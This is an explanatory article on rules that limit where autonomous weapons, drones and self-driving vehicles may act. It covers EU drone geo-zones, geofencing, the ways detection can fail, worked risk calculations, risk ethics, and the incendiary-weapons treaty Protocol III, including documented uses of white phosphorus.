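# Limiting where autonomous weapons, drones and vehicles may act

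## What does it mean to make a machine's permission depend on where it is?

Location-based limits on autonomous machines are rules that allow a machine to do something in one place, or under one set of conditions, but not in another. They exist for weapons that select their own targets, for drones and for self-driving vehicles. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might follow a stored route from open water across a harbour to a town, with no pilot able to intervene. What it is allowed to do can change at the harbour and again at the town, even though the aircraft stays the same.

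Suppose the drone carries a camera and flies somewhere in the European Union. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's main law on flying drones, a small drone can generally fly without prior permission only while a pilot keeps it in sight and under control. This flight does not meet that condition, so it needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, which lists the locations where the flight may take place. The stretch over open water is easy because hardly anybody is underneath. Over the harbour, the state may have published a zone in which every flight also needs the consent of whoever manages the area. Guidance from EASA (2021), the EU's aviation safety agency, gives parks and industrial sites as examples, and a port would be similar. Permission to fly over the town may be impossible to get, since states can declare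 city centres no-fly zones, according to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *City centres can be designated as no-fly zones under new EU rules* (2019).

If the aircraft carried a warhead instead of a camera, and software that picks the target, it would be an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Militaries already have such weapons. Peter Maurer, a former president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gave the example in an ICRC speech of defending warships at sea against incoming missiles. In the harbour, though, a merchant ship may lie beside a frigate, and in the town nearly everything within reach is civilian. No treaty sets the point on this route where the aircraft's owners must switch the weapon off. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that would confine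 such weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, which would rule out the town and probably the harbour.

### Kinds of zone

A *zone* is a place or set of conditions, with a boundary, within which something is permitted or prohibited. A *geographic zone* is defined by coordinates. *Geofencing Basics*, an aviation safety article, describes a typical example proposed by the airports' trade association: a no-fly area for unauthorised drones that extends from an airport's perimeter fence out to a set distance and up to a set height.

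A *contextual zone* is any place where a certain thing is present or happening, such as a crowd, snow or a closed road. EU law forbids pilots of ordinary small drones to fly over "assemblies of people", which the European Commission defines as gatherings so dense that the people in them cannot move away. A market square may be such a zone on Saturday morning but not that night, when the crowd has gone. The same law keeps these drones away from any place where an emergency response is under way, unless the emergency services agree. Some rules fall between contextual zones and zones fixed on a map. For example, one group of drones must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial or recreational areas. An official could draw these areas on a map, but the law gives no coordinates, so somebody has to decide whether a beach with a kiosk counts.

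Both geographic and contextual zones can be long-lasting or temporary. An airport perimeter may remain for decades, while another geographic zone exists for only one evening. EASA's *Geo-Zones*, a guide for drone pilots, mentions limits on flying hours because of a nearby concert or sports game. Most contextual zones are temporary, but a town is a lasting one. Protocol III, a treaty on incendiary weapons, classes a town as a *concentration of civilians*, a term that covers any gathering of civilians, permanent or temporary, including a column of refugees on a road.

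Rule-makers can list the places where a machine may act or the places where it may not, and the choice determines whether it may act in a place that nobody considered. EU drone law uses both methods. A small drone that stays within its pilot's sight may fly wherever the general conditions allow, unless a state has closed the area. The camera aircraft's authorisation instead names the permitted locations. If no official has ever assessed an island in the bay, the aircraft may fly over it under a list of forbidden places but not under a list of permitted ones. The permitted list is more cautious, but it also rules out some flights that would have harmed nobody. It can still become outdated, for instance when a hospital opens a helipad inside an approved area.

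Zones can also loosen the rules. States may mark out areas where drones can fly higher than the usual 120 metres, weigh more than 25 kilograms or go beyond the pilot's sight without individual permission. EASA notes that this is useful for model aircraft.

For a machine acting alone, the most important distinction is between an *enforced limit*, which the machine itself will not cross, and a *warning limit*, which produces an alert and leaves the decision to a human. A *geofence* is software that compares a machine's estimated position with a stored boundary and responds near or across it. It can provide either kind of limit. An EASA task force's *Study and Recommendations regarding Unmanned Aircraft System Geo-Limitations* separated the two, listing built-in warnings to the pilot as one possible requirement and geofencing, with position-sensing and control of the aircraft, as another. Everyday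 usage is looser, and EASA's own guide for pilots treats "geo-awareness" and "geofencing" as two names for the same thing.

EU law distinguishes geo-awareness from geofencing. Geo-awareness detects a possible breach and alerts the pilot, so it is a warning limit. The current European technical standard, CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), in effect since May 2026, sets minimum performance for the alert and makes geofencing optional. Parrot's *How to use the geoawareness feature in FreeFlight 7* (2023), a drone maker's manual, shows how weak such a limit can be. The alert is on by default, but the user can switch it off in the advanced settings, and the pilot remains responsible throughout.

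An alert may be enough for a pilot who is watching a screen, but it doesn't help with the autonomous aircraft crossing the harbour. The European Commission defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so an alert would not reach anyone who could act on it.

### Four parts, each of which can fail alone

Any scheme of this sort needs a *rule* stating what the machine may do where, *data* describing the boundary, *detection* of the zone the machine is in, and a *response* at the boundary. Under similar guidance from the University of York, developers of self-driving vehicles must define the operating conditions, then show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and reaches a safe state when that happens. The guidance doesn't list data separately, but a scheme that uses zones drawn on a map should, because an accurate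 position is useless if the boundary is wrong.

A machine can obey a location rule exactly and still endanger people if the rule is bad. Suppose a port authority allows flights over a ferry quay at any hour. An aircraft has a current map, knows its position to the metre and would turn back at the edge of the permitted area. On the day of a regatta, it flies over several thousand people packed onto the quay, as the rule allows. Better sensors would not prevent this, because nobody instructed the aircraft to look for a crowd. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives a military example of a weapon set to strike the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, in an area where civilians may be fleeing in similar trucks. The weapon could stay inside its area, correctly match a truck to its target description and still hit a family fleeing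 the fighting.

Data fails when the boundary stored in the machine differs from the one in force. If the port authority extended its restricted zone last month and the aircraft still carries the old file, the aircraft will stop at the old boundary, inside the restricted zone, even though the rule, positioning and response all work. Human pilots have had a similar problem. In October 2023, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warned in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* that the zone information built into some manufacturers' drones did not match the official publications. The mismatch had contributed to incidents in which pilots did not know they were inside restricted airspace. The regulator told pilots not to rely on the built-in maps alone.

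Temporary zones make this harder, since authorities often announce them through separate notices. Ireland's regulator offers its zones as a downloadable file, but IAA's *UAS Geographical Zones* labels the file as for reference only and tells users to check the temporary notices before each flight. A person can read those notices, but an autonomous aircraft needs someone to convert them into data it can load.

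Even with the right rule and the right map, the aircraft still has to establish where it is. Most outdoor machines use *satellite positioning*, such as GPS, which calculates a position from the timing of satellite signals. An adversary can drown out those signals (*jamming*) or imitate them so that the receiver computes a false position (*spoofing*). A spoofed receiver might place the aircraft a kilometre out to sea while it is above rooftops, and the software would then apply the rule for the sea. *Geofencing Basics* states that a geofencing system should provide, among other things, information on whether its position data is valid. That helps when the receiver can detect a problem, which good spoofing is meant to prevent.

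Even a perfect position reading may not show whether a machine is inside a contextual zone. A camera has to detect the crowd in the market square, perhaps under awnings. The detector can *miss* a boundary crossing or raise a *false alarm*, reporting a crossing that has not happened. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A detector that flags every cluster of people will rarely miss a crowd, but it will also turn the aircraft back at a bus queue. This trade-off limits how good a *runtime monitor* can be, which is the component that checks during operation whether the machine is still within its permitted conditions.

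Finally, the aircraft can detect the town's boundary correctly but respond too late. At 20 metres a second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop, so if it starts braking at the boundary, it stops over the first houses. EU rules allow for this by surrounding the volume where the operator plans to fly with a contingency volume for abnormal situations. A buffer on the ground around both protects people if the aircraft leaves them altogether. Stopping can also be the wrong response, if the aircraft ends up hovering in the approach path of a rescue helicopter. Sometimes the aircraft doesn't respond at all. EASA describes the "fly away", in which a drone loses its link to the pilot's controls and keeps going. If it also loses the GPS signal, it can neither detect the boundary nor start its automatic return home.

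### Who sets the limit and who applies it

The definition of an autonomous weapon is disputed in weapons law. The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if, after a human activates it, information from its sensors triggers the use of force against anything that fits a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Landmines and some ships' close-range defensive guns meet this definition, but an aircraft that steers itself to a harbour and waits for a human to choose the target does not. Others define the term differently, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on it in the United States.

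States set limits on these weapons through treaties and national policy, and commanders set the area for a particular attack. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the governing American policy, requires testing and training that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the geographic limit was new and that the earlier text limited only time. International rules are less developed. A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*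 (2026). States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes its legal status as unsettled.

Responsibility for applying the limit falls first on the commander. The ICRC reads the law as requiring whoever activates the weapon to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, because it will strike without further approval. Almost all such weapons today have a supervising operator who can step in. Without one, what happens at the boundary depends on the machine alone.

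Of the three fields, drone regulation, which covers aircraft from toys to delivery vehicles, makes the most explicit use of mapped zones. In the EU, each member state defines its own zones and must publish them in a common digital format with their period of validity. Manufacturers build the software that displays them. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reports that DJI, the largest drone maker, has relied only on official national data for its class-labelled models in Europe since January 2026. The operator must keep the data on the drone up to date, and the pilot must comply with the zone restrictions. In the United States, the rule that would govern flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

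Self-driving vehicles have an *operational design domain*, or ODD: the conditions, including places, in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, also covers weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle built to operate only inside a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The developer writes the ODD, since it describes what the developer built, and a regulator may then license the vehicle for a narrower set of conditions. When conditions move outside the domain, the vehicle has to hand control to a human driver or reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. A taxi with nobody at the wheel has only the second option, and it must detect changes such as the start of snowfall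 itself.

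## When is place a good reason to allow or forbid an action?

Limits on weapons, drones and driverless taxis all rely on much the same argument for treating places differently. It has four premises:

1. The action has a much higher expected harm in some places than in others. (Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it is, added up.)
2. Place is a good proxy for that difference.
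3. The machine can detect which zone it is in.
4. The limit costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all four hold, a limit by place is better than no limit. Some other restriction might still be better, such as a ban everywhere or a cap on weight.

### How much the harm differs

Researchers usually estimate the danger from a falling drone by multiplying several quantities. *Safety risk posed to persons on the ground by commercial UAS-based services* (Blom and Jiang, 2021) uses the failure rate per flight hour, the area a crash endangers, the density of people, the share of them without shelter, and the chance that a hit is fatal. The first three are enough for a simple example.

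Suppose a drone fails once in 10,000 flight hours and endangers 10 square metres (0.00001 square kilometres) when it falls. Over a city of 5,000 people per square kilometre, the average crash hits 5,000 × 0.00001 = 0.05 people. Dividing by 10,000 gives an expected 5 people hit per million flight hours. Over water with 0.01 people per square kilometre, the expected number is 1 per 100 billion flight hours. One hour over the city therefore does as much expected harm as 500,000 hours over the water.

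The inputs are realistic. EASA consultation documents mention an endangered area of about 8 square metres for a drone one metre across. The failure rate is less certain. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2022) describes earlier work that simply assumed one accident per 10,000 flight hours in urban areas and one per 100,000 in suburbs. But the failure rate cancels out of the comparison if it is the same in both places, so the factor of 500,000 depends only on how many people are under the drone.

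The example leaves out shelter and crowding. Blom and Jiang assume that shelter leaves only one person in ten exposed, which would cut the city figure to 5 per 10 million hours. At an outdoor concert with one person per square metre, a crash would hit ten people, 200 times the city average.

A map of people on the ground also leaves out the risk to other aircraft, which is distributed differently. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) plots recorded flights around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and finds traffic in only 9.3% of the airspace studied. In January 2025 an airliner and a helicopter collided near that airport and fell into the Potomac River, which a map of people on the ground would have marked as one of the safest places to fly.

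For weapons, the difference between places is real but harder to measure. AOAV (2026), a British charity that counts casualties of explosive weapons from English-language news reports, found that civilians made up 96% of those killed and injured in populated areas in 2025, against 31% elsewhere. Its figures for the previous decade, reported in Airwars' *90 percent of victims of explosive weapons in cities are civilians* (2021), were similar, at 91% and 25%. These are shares of casualties, so they don't measure the harm per strike, and news reports probably miss many soldiers killed at the front. Still, civilians made up nearly a third of casualties outside populated areas, so being outside a town is not enough to make a place safe to attack.

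### When place is a poor proxy

Drones are generally safer to fly over emptier places, because a falling drone endangers the people underneath. But driving on American roads is deadlier per mile in rural areas than in urban ones. *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on rural roads in 2024, against 1.01 on urban roads. Crashes in which a vehicle left its lane or the road accounted for 63% of rural deaths and 36% of urban ones.

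Speed may explain part of this. In rural fatal crashes, 72% of drivers were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more, while in urban fatal crashes, 66% were on roads with limits of 50 or less. These figures describe human drivers, some of them drunk, so they don't show where a self-driving car would be safest. But they show that a rule-maker has to know what causes the harm before using place as a proxy for it. If the cause is speed, a rule about speed addresses it more directly than a rule about rural roads.

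Even for drones, the proxy gets worse as the map gets coarser. EASA's current population maps give a single density for each area, though future versions may vary with time. A business district can be packed at noon and nearly empty at midnight, so the University of Southampton (2024) built a risk model that maps people by both place and time. It warns that census data can still overestimate the risk in urban areas. Limits based on an overestimate forbid flights that would have been safe.

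### When the machine is wrong about its zone

The calculation so far assumes that a drone treated as being over water really is over water. Suppose instead that for one in every 1,000 hours it believes it is over water, it is actually over the city. The expected number of people hit per hour is then

0.999 × (1 in 100 billion) + 0.001 × (5 in a million) ≈ 5 in a billion.

That is about 500 times the figure for water alone. Almost all the risk of the permissive zone comes from the rare hours when the drone is actually somewhere else. For misdetection to add no more risk than the water itself, the error rate could be at most about one hour in 500,000. A larger difference in risk between places strengthens the case for a limit by place, but also makes the limit more dependent on accurate detection.

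The flights could still be acceptable. Blom and Jiang give a common benchmark, taken from commercial aviation, of 7.6 deaths on the ground per 100 million flight hours. Even if every hit were fatal and nobody had shelter, the death rate in the example with misdetection would be about one-fifteenth of that. A regulator who cared only about this benchmark could accept an error rate of roughly one hour in 70.

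However, the calculation treats detection errors and crashes as independent, and they may share a cause. A fault that sends a drone off course may also make it more likely to fall. An operator might also use a less reliable drone over water because the rule treats water as safe, and that drone would be the one to end up over the city by mistake. Spoofing is worse because an attacker can choose when and where the error happens.

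American rocket rules address these problems. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* and the sections that follow it in the federal regulations, a launch operator must calculate the risk both with the flight safety system working and with it failing. The system, which ends the flight of a rocket that breaches its limits, must also abort if tracking data becomes invalid and continued flight could breach a limit. The operator must allow for the delay before the system acts, and must design the limits to avoid aborts that would put the public at more risk than continued flight. Whether drones, weapons and cars can meet comparable standards depends on their measured detection performance, which varies widely.

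### What the limit costs

A limit deprives people of whatever good the forbidden actions would have done, minus what they can get by other means. For drone deliveries this loss could be large because, as Blom and Jiang point out, many potential customers live in the urban areas where regulators don't yet consider drones safe enough to fly.

They cite an estimate that drones could deliver 161 million parcels a year in the Paris region. In their model, drones fly at 15 metres a second from a hub to addresses up to about 3 kilometres away, so an average round trip takes under five minutes. That comes to roughly 12.5 million flight hours a year. If drones like the one in the example made all those trips over areas as densely populated as the example's city, with one person in ten exposed, they would hit about six people a year. To decide whether a ban is worthwhile, a regulator would have to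 compare that harm with the value of the deliveries and the number of people delivery vans would hit instead.

The harm a ban does also depends on what the drone carries. Stopping a defibrillator from crossing the city is much worse than stopping a pair of socks, although the danger to people below is the same. This is a reason for exceptions based on purpose, which a rule based only on place cannot provide. False alarms add to the harm, since each one stops a flight that was allowed.

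### The people who live in the permitted zone

So far the argument has counted total harm. A low total can hide a high risk to a few people.

If operators fly the example's drone for 100,000 hours a year, spread evenly over 10 square kilometres of city, it crashes ten times a year and, with 50,000 people below, hits one person every two years on average. If the regulator then moves all the flights to a valley of the same size with ten residents, the expected number of people hit falls from 0.5 a year to 0.0001, a large improvement by the usual measure. But someone outdoors in the valley faces the same risk as someone outdoors in the city did, one in 100,000 a year, because the chance of a falling drone hitting a particular person doesn't depend on how many others live nearby.

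Blom and Jiang define *individual risk* as the probability that an average unprotected person living permanently at a given spot dies from a crash there within a year. *Collective risk* is the expected number of deaths across the whole area. Zoning by population density controls collective risk but can leave individual risk unchanged.

A fixed limit on deaths per flight hour can even increase the risk to each person in a sparsely populated area, because it lets the failure rate rise as density falls. If the example's drone only just met such a limit in the city, the limit would allow a drone in the valley to fail 5,000 times as often, or once every two hours, though no sensible operator would fly it. At that rate, a resident who stayed outdoors would have about a one in 20 chance of being hit each year.

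Blom and Jiang show the same effect in a less extreme case, a hypothetical delivery service whose drones exactly meet the commercial aviation benchmark per flight hour. Flights converge on the hub, so the people living closest to it face the most risk. With one delivery per person per year, 0.2% of residents face an annual risk above one in a million. The share rises to 19.5% at ten deliveries and 100% at 100 deliveries. These percentages are the same at any population density. Around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the Dutch authorities banned new housing where the annual risk from aircraft exceeded one in a million, and demolished homes where it exceeded one in 100,000. At 100 deliveries per person, a fifth of residents would have to leave their homes under the Schiphol rule. The model overstates the risk to people who are mostly indoors because it assumes they are unsheltered, but it demonstrates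 that limiting risk per flight hour does not limit the total risk to any one household.

The moral objection comes from risk ethics. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that standard risk analysis wrongly adds up harms and benefits regardless of whose they are. He imagines a gas leak at a factory. A repairman sent in to fix it would have a 90% chance of dying, while venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10), but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to do it because it is unfair to him. He proposes that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which that person benefits. Under this rule, the valley's residents could reasonably complain if all the parcels went to the city.

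Someone who wants to minimize total deaths can reply that Hansson's choice leads to about nine more deaths on average, and that those people matter too. There's no agreed way to settle this. Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) notes that conventional risk analysis adds up risks and benefits across everyone, while clinical trials require the risk to each participant to be worth it for that participant. According to the paper, both practices seem to come more from tradition than from explicit justification.

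Regulators setting zones rarely face a choice as stark as the gas leak. They can cap both kinds of risk, as the American launch rules do. Those rules allow at most one expected casualty among the public per 10,000 launches, and at most a one-in-a-million chance of casualty for any individual per launch. But because the limits apply to each launch separately, someone exposed to the maximum individual risk beside a pad with 50 launches a year could face a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. An annual cap would limit this cumulative risk. Rotating drone routes spreads the risk more fairly without reducing the total, while making drones more reliable reduces the risk for everybody.

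### Crowds, spreading zones and porous boundaries

Average population density can also understate the risk to a crowd. Suppose a harbour district covers 10 square kilometres, and all 5,000 people in it are standing on one quay of 5,000 square metres. The district's average density is 500 people per square kilometre. For a drone whose crash would affect 10 square metres, that average predicts 0.005 people hit, which is correct only if the drone is equally likely to fall anywhere in the district. If its route follows the quay, a crash hits ten people.

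Yet some models still use a single population density for a whole administrative unit, as *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) does. Drone operators have also averaged density along the flight. According to the consultancy Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, international drone guidance describes that approach as better suited to crewed aircraft, where the people most at risk are passengers, who are exposed for the whole journey. A person on the quay is exposed only when the drone is overhead, so including an hour over open water lowers the average density without reducing that person's risk.

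Finer maps help, and *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* uses high-resolution maps instead of a single average for the flight. But no stored map will show an unannounced gathering, so the rule also needs a contextual zone for crowds. Another remedy is to cap the number of casualties expected if the drone crashes. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, calls this number *conditional expected casualties*. In the drone example, it is 0.05 over the city and 10 over the packed quay, however reliable the drone is. With a cap, an operator can't justify flying over a crowd by pointing out that the drone rarely fails.

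Critics also worry that permitted zones tend to grow. Some growth follows from the argument itself. If drones become ten times more reliable, they can fly over ground ten times as crowded with the same expected harm per hour. Blom and Jiang expect that future rules could open cities to small commercial drones on this basis. This is reasonable as long as the reliability is demonstrated and the number of flights doesn't grow even faster. Expansion is more worrying when it happens because operators have got used to the zone and nothing has gone wrong yet. At the example's failure rate and density, drones would be expected to hit only five people in a million flight hours over a city, so a clean record over a few thousand hours is very weak evidence of safety. Rules that require evidence for each expansion, and that shrink the zone again when the evidence turns out to be wrong, would answer most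 of this objection.

Finally, a machine that fails inside its permitted area can still cause harm outside it. A drone that fails at height, for example, keeps moving as it falls. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) considers search and rescue over thinly populated land, where a crash would probably hurt nobody. It still sets a target of less than one uncontrolled crash per 10 million flight hours, partly because a drone that has lost control could leave its geofence and enter airspace used by other aircraft.

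The standard reply is to add a buffer, but buffers shrink the permitted area. In one study, Egis used circles with a radius of 191 metres to represent where a drone might come down. A buffer that wide inside each edge of a 500-metre-wide shipping channel would leave a usable strip of 118 metres. In a dense city, buffers could leave no permitted area at all.

### Bans, lighter machines and human approval

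Limiting where a machine may act competes with three other restrictions.

A total ban needs no detection and no map. It is also easier to enforce, because any use of the machine is a violation and an inspector doesn't have to reconstruct where it went. But it also gives up useful actions in safe places. In the drone example, banning flights over water would prevent one person being hit per 200 million flight hours, even with misdetection included, which is too small a benefit to justify losing those flights. A ban becomes attractive if the machine often misidentifies its zone, if an adversary can cause that error, or if even the permitted places are dangerous.

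Limits on speed, weight or force apply everywhere, so they work even when a machine can't determine its location. *Who Can Safely Wait?* (2026) bounds the danger on the ground with a circle whose radius is a fixed minimum plus the distance the drone can fly at top speed in a set time. With a minimum of 5 metres and a time of 2 seconds, halving the top speed from 20 to 10 metres a second shrinks the radius from 45 to 25 metres and the area by more than two thirds. CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* puts a drone that weighs up to 250 grams and flies no faster than 25 metres a second in the lowest ground-risk class, whatever the population density. Zoning such a drone therefore adds little protection for people on the ground.

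But a machine that light cannot carry much, and zoning has far more effect on bigger ones. Blom and Jiang report earlier estimates of how reliable drones must be over urban areas to match commercial aviation's benchmark. A drone under 2 kilograms could fail about once in 3,000 hours, while one above 4.5 tonnes could fail only once in 50 million hours. Weight accounts for a factor of about 17,000, much less than the factor of 500,000 between the example's city and its water. Operators can also combine the two approaches. American launch rules accept "physical containment", which means showing that a rocket lacks the energy for its hazards to reach beyond an area cleared of the public. Similarly, a drone with too little battery to reach the town would stay out of it without needing to track its own position.

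Human approval of each act works better when acts are few, there is time to think, and the decisive facts are ones that neither a map nor a sensor captures. A rocket launch fits this description, and the launch rules in eCFR require a mission director with authority to give final approval. Even there, the director gives approval before the flight, and the safety system enforces the limits after that. Parcel deliveries are too numerous for this approach. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 161 million deliveries in the Paris estimate would take about 1.3 million hours a year, or roughly 800 full-time staff, who would probably stop looking closely after the first few hundred. Approval also requires a working link to the machine. An aircraft that has lost its link over the harbour can't receive approval and has only its built-in limits.

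## What have treaties that restrict weapons by place achieved?

States restricted weapons by place long before any weapon could pick its own targets. The clearest example is Protocol III, the source of the term *concentration of civilians*. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose members choose which of its protocols to accept. JURIST counts 128 members of the convention. By August 2026, 117 states had accepted Protocol III, according to *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

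The protocol grew out of public anger at American use of napalm in Vietnam. Government experts met in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976. Some states wanted to ban incendiary weapons altogether, but that idea failed, which *Uncontrolled Burn* attributes to the Cold War. In 1980 states settled for restrictions that depend mostly on where the target is.

### What Protocol III forbids

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons*, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, defines an incendiary weapon in Article 1 as one "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, using flame or heat from a chemical reaction in a substance delivered on the target. Flame-throwers, shells, rockets, grenades, mines and bombs can qualify. The definition excludes munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as flares, tracers and smoke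 shells. It also excludes munitions that combine fire with blast, fragments or armour penetration, provided that the fire is meant for targets like vehicles and buildings and not specifically for burning people.

The same article defines the zone as a concentration of civilians, and its examples include towns, villages, inhabited parts of cities, camps, refugee columns and groups of nomads. The treaty sets no minimum number or density of people and no distance from the edge. A town of 20,000 clearly qualifies, but whether a dozen farm workers in a field do is a matter of judgement.

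The first paragraph of Article 2 bans attacks with incendiary weapons on civilians and civilian objects anywhere. The general law of war forbids such attacks with any weapon. The second paragraph bans attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on any *military objective* within a concentration of civilians. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

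This second paragraph is unusually strict. Under the general law, a commander may attack a military objective even if civilians will probably die, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The second paragraph drops this test and applies "in all circumstances", however valuable the target.

The third paragraph covers all other incendiary weapons, such as artillery shells and ground-launched rockets. They too may not be used against a military objective within a concentration of civilians, unless the objective is "clearly separated" from the concentration and the attacker takes all feasible precautions to confine the fire to the objective and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. *Feasible* means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

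The last paragraph protects forests and other plant cover, unless they hide combatants or military objectives or are military objectives themselves. A forest can therefore lose its protection when a platoon enters and regain it when the platoon leaves.

### One depot, three attacks

If an army supplies its tanks from a fuel depot in the middle of an inhabited town, Protocol III forbids an attacker to drop an incendiary bomb on the depot, even at night with an accurate bomb. The ban probably still applies if the depot stands in a large open yard inside the town. Under the third paragraph, an objective can be both "within" a concentration of civilians and "clearly separated" from it, and only the rule on ground-launched weapons makes an exception for separation. Protocol III doesn't protect the depot from an ordinary explosive bomb. Only the general law governs that attack, and it may allow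 it.

If the depot instead stands in open country beside an empty road, the attacker may bomb it with incendiaries, subject to the general law. A column of refugees a kilometre long, walking down that road at 4 kilometres an hour, would take 15 minutes to pass. The treaty doesn't say how near a column the depot must be to count as within a concentration of civilians, so the commander has to choose a distance. If a cautious commander rules out the bombing from when the first walkers come within 250 metres of the depot until the last are 250 metres beyond it, the column must walk 1.5 kilometres, which takes about 22 minutes. An aircraft that took off an hour earlier with valid permission could arrive during that period.

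If the attacker shells the same depot from the ground while the refugees pass, whether incendiary shells are legal depends on the gap between the depot and the refugees. If people are walking along the depot's fence, there is no clear separation and the shells are illegal. If the road runs 400 metres away across bare fields, the attacker can argue that the depot is clearly separated from the concentration of civilians, or isn't within it at all. The gap needed depends on how far a shell scatters burning material. Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic report that a white phosphorus munition bursting in the air spreads burning pieces over a circle 125 to 250 metres across. Centred on the depot, the larger circle would reach 125 metres in every direction, and wind or a shell that lands off target could extend that. A 50-metre gap would be far too small.

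### White phosphorus

Protocol III probably doesn't cover white phosphorus munitions. White phosphorus ignites on contact with air, burns at around 815°C and gives off thick white smoke. Armies use it to hide troops, light up or mark targets, and set fire to fuel and ammunition. Manufacturers generally design the shells to make smoke or light, so they fail the "primarily designed" test, even though the burns can be as bad as napalm's or worse. Pieces left in a wound can catch fire again. *Uncontrolled Burn* describes an eight-year-old Afghan girl who reached an American military hospital in 2009 with white phosphorus in her throat. When the staff gave her oxygen, the phosphorus reignited and melted the mask.

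Critics therefore want a definition based on what a weapon does to people. Armies reasonably reply that smoke also protects soldiers, and that a definition covering everything that can burn somebody would include tracers and signal flares. A restriction by place could answer much of this objection, because an army could still use smoke shells over open ground and would lose only the right to burst them over towns.

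But changing the definition might not be enough. Every prohibition in Article 2 concerns making something "the object of attack". A commander who fires white phosphorus over a village to hide a column of tanks could say he is not attacking anything there. An effective rule would have to cover using burning munitions over a concentration of civilians for any purpose.

Protocol III, the current treaty, did not bind the countries responsible for the best-known uses of white phosphorus. *The CCW should review Protocol III to better protect civilians*, a statement by the British disarmament group Article 36, cites civilian suffering from the substance in Fallujah, Iraq, in 2004 and in Gaza in 2009. The United States, which used it in Iraq, did not join the protocol until 2009. Israel has never accepted the protocol. In Gaza, its forces burst white phosphorus over the headquarters of the UN agency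 for Palestinian refugees, injuring three people and starting fires that destroyed warehouses holding $3.7 million of medical supplies.

The most recent well-documented case is from the southern Lebanese town of Yohmor. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026) concludes that the Israeli military fired white phosphorus from artillery over homes there on 3 March 2026, based on eight images whose location its researchers confirmed. Some of the images show workers putting out fires on roofs and in a car. The Israeli military denied knowledge of such use, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Human Rights Watch says that Israel has been illegally using white phosphorus*. Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at TU Delft, has used videos and photographs to record 286 bursts of white phosphorus over southern Lebanon between October 2023 and May 2026, though Human Rights Watch has not independently checked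 those from 2023 and 2024.

The treaty did not cover the munition used in Yohmor because Israel is not a party and because the munition did not meet the "primarily designed" test. The munition was fired from the ground, so the weaker rule would have applied, but even that rule would have forbidden the attack if Israel had been a party and the munition had met the test. Any military objective among the houses was not clearly separated from them, and if there was no military objective, the first paragraph would have applied. In a case like this, membership and the definition matter much more than the means of delivery.

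None of this makes the attack lawful. Human Rights Watch argues that bursting white phosphorus in the air over a populated area is indiscriminate, and so breaks the general law that binds every state, because the burning pieces land on soldiers and civilians alike. A specific ban would still be useful because photographs of the burst over an inhabited town would settle most of the case. Under the general rule, an investigator has to ask what the target was and how the attacker chose the munition.

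Pressure outside the treaty had some effect for a time. After the outcry over Gaza, the Israeli military told the country's High Court in 2013 that it would stop using white phosphorus in built-up areas, apart from two exceptions that it disclosed only to the judges. The army had set itself a limit by place. Human Rights Watch documented air-burst white phosphorus over Gaza again in October 2023.

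States that have accepted Protocol III and use weapons it clearly covers, such as Ukraine, offer a better test of whether it restrains anyone. In September 2024, videos showed Ukrainian drones pouring burning thermite, a mixture of metal powder and metal oxide, on tree lines where Russian troops were sheltering. Thermite used this way is plainly an incendiary weapon, but the protocol allows armies to burn trees that hide combatants, so Ukraine was using it where the treaty permits. However, Ukraine had little reason to burn its own towns anyway, and the videos don't show what its commanders would have done without the treaty.

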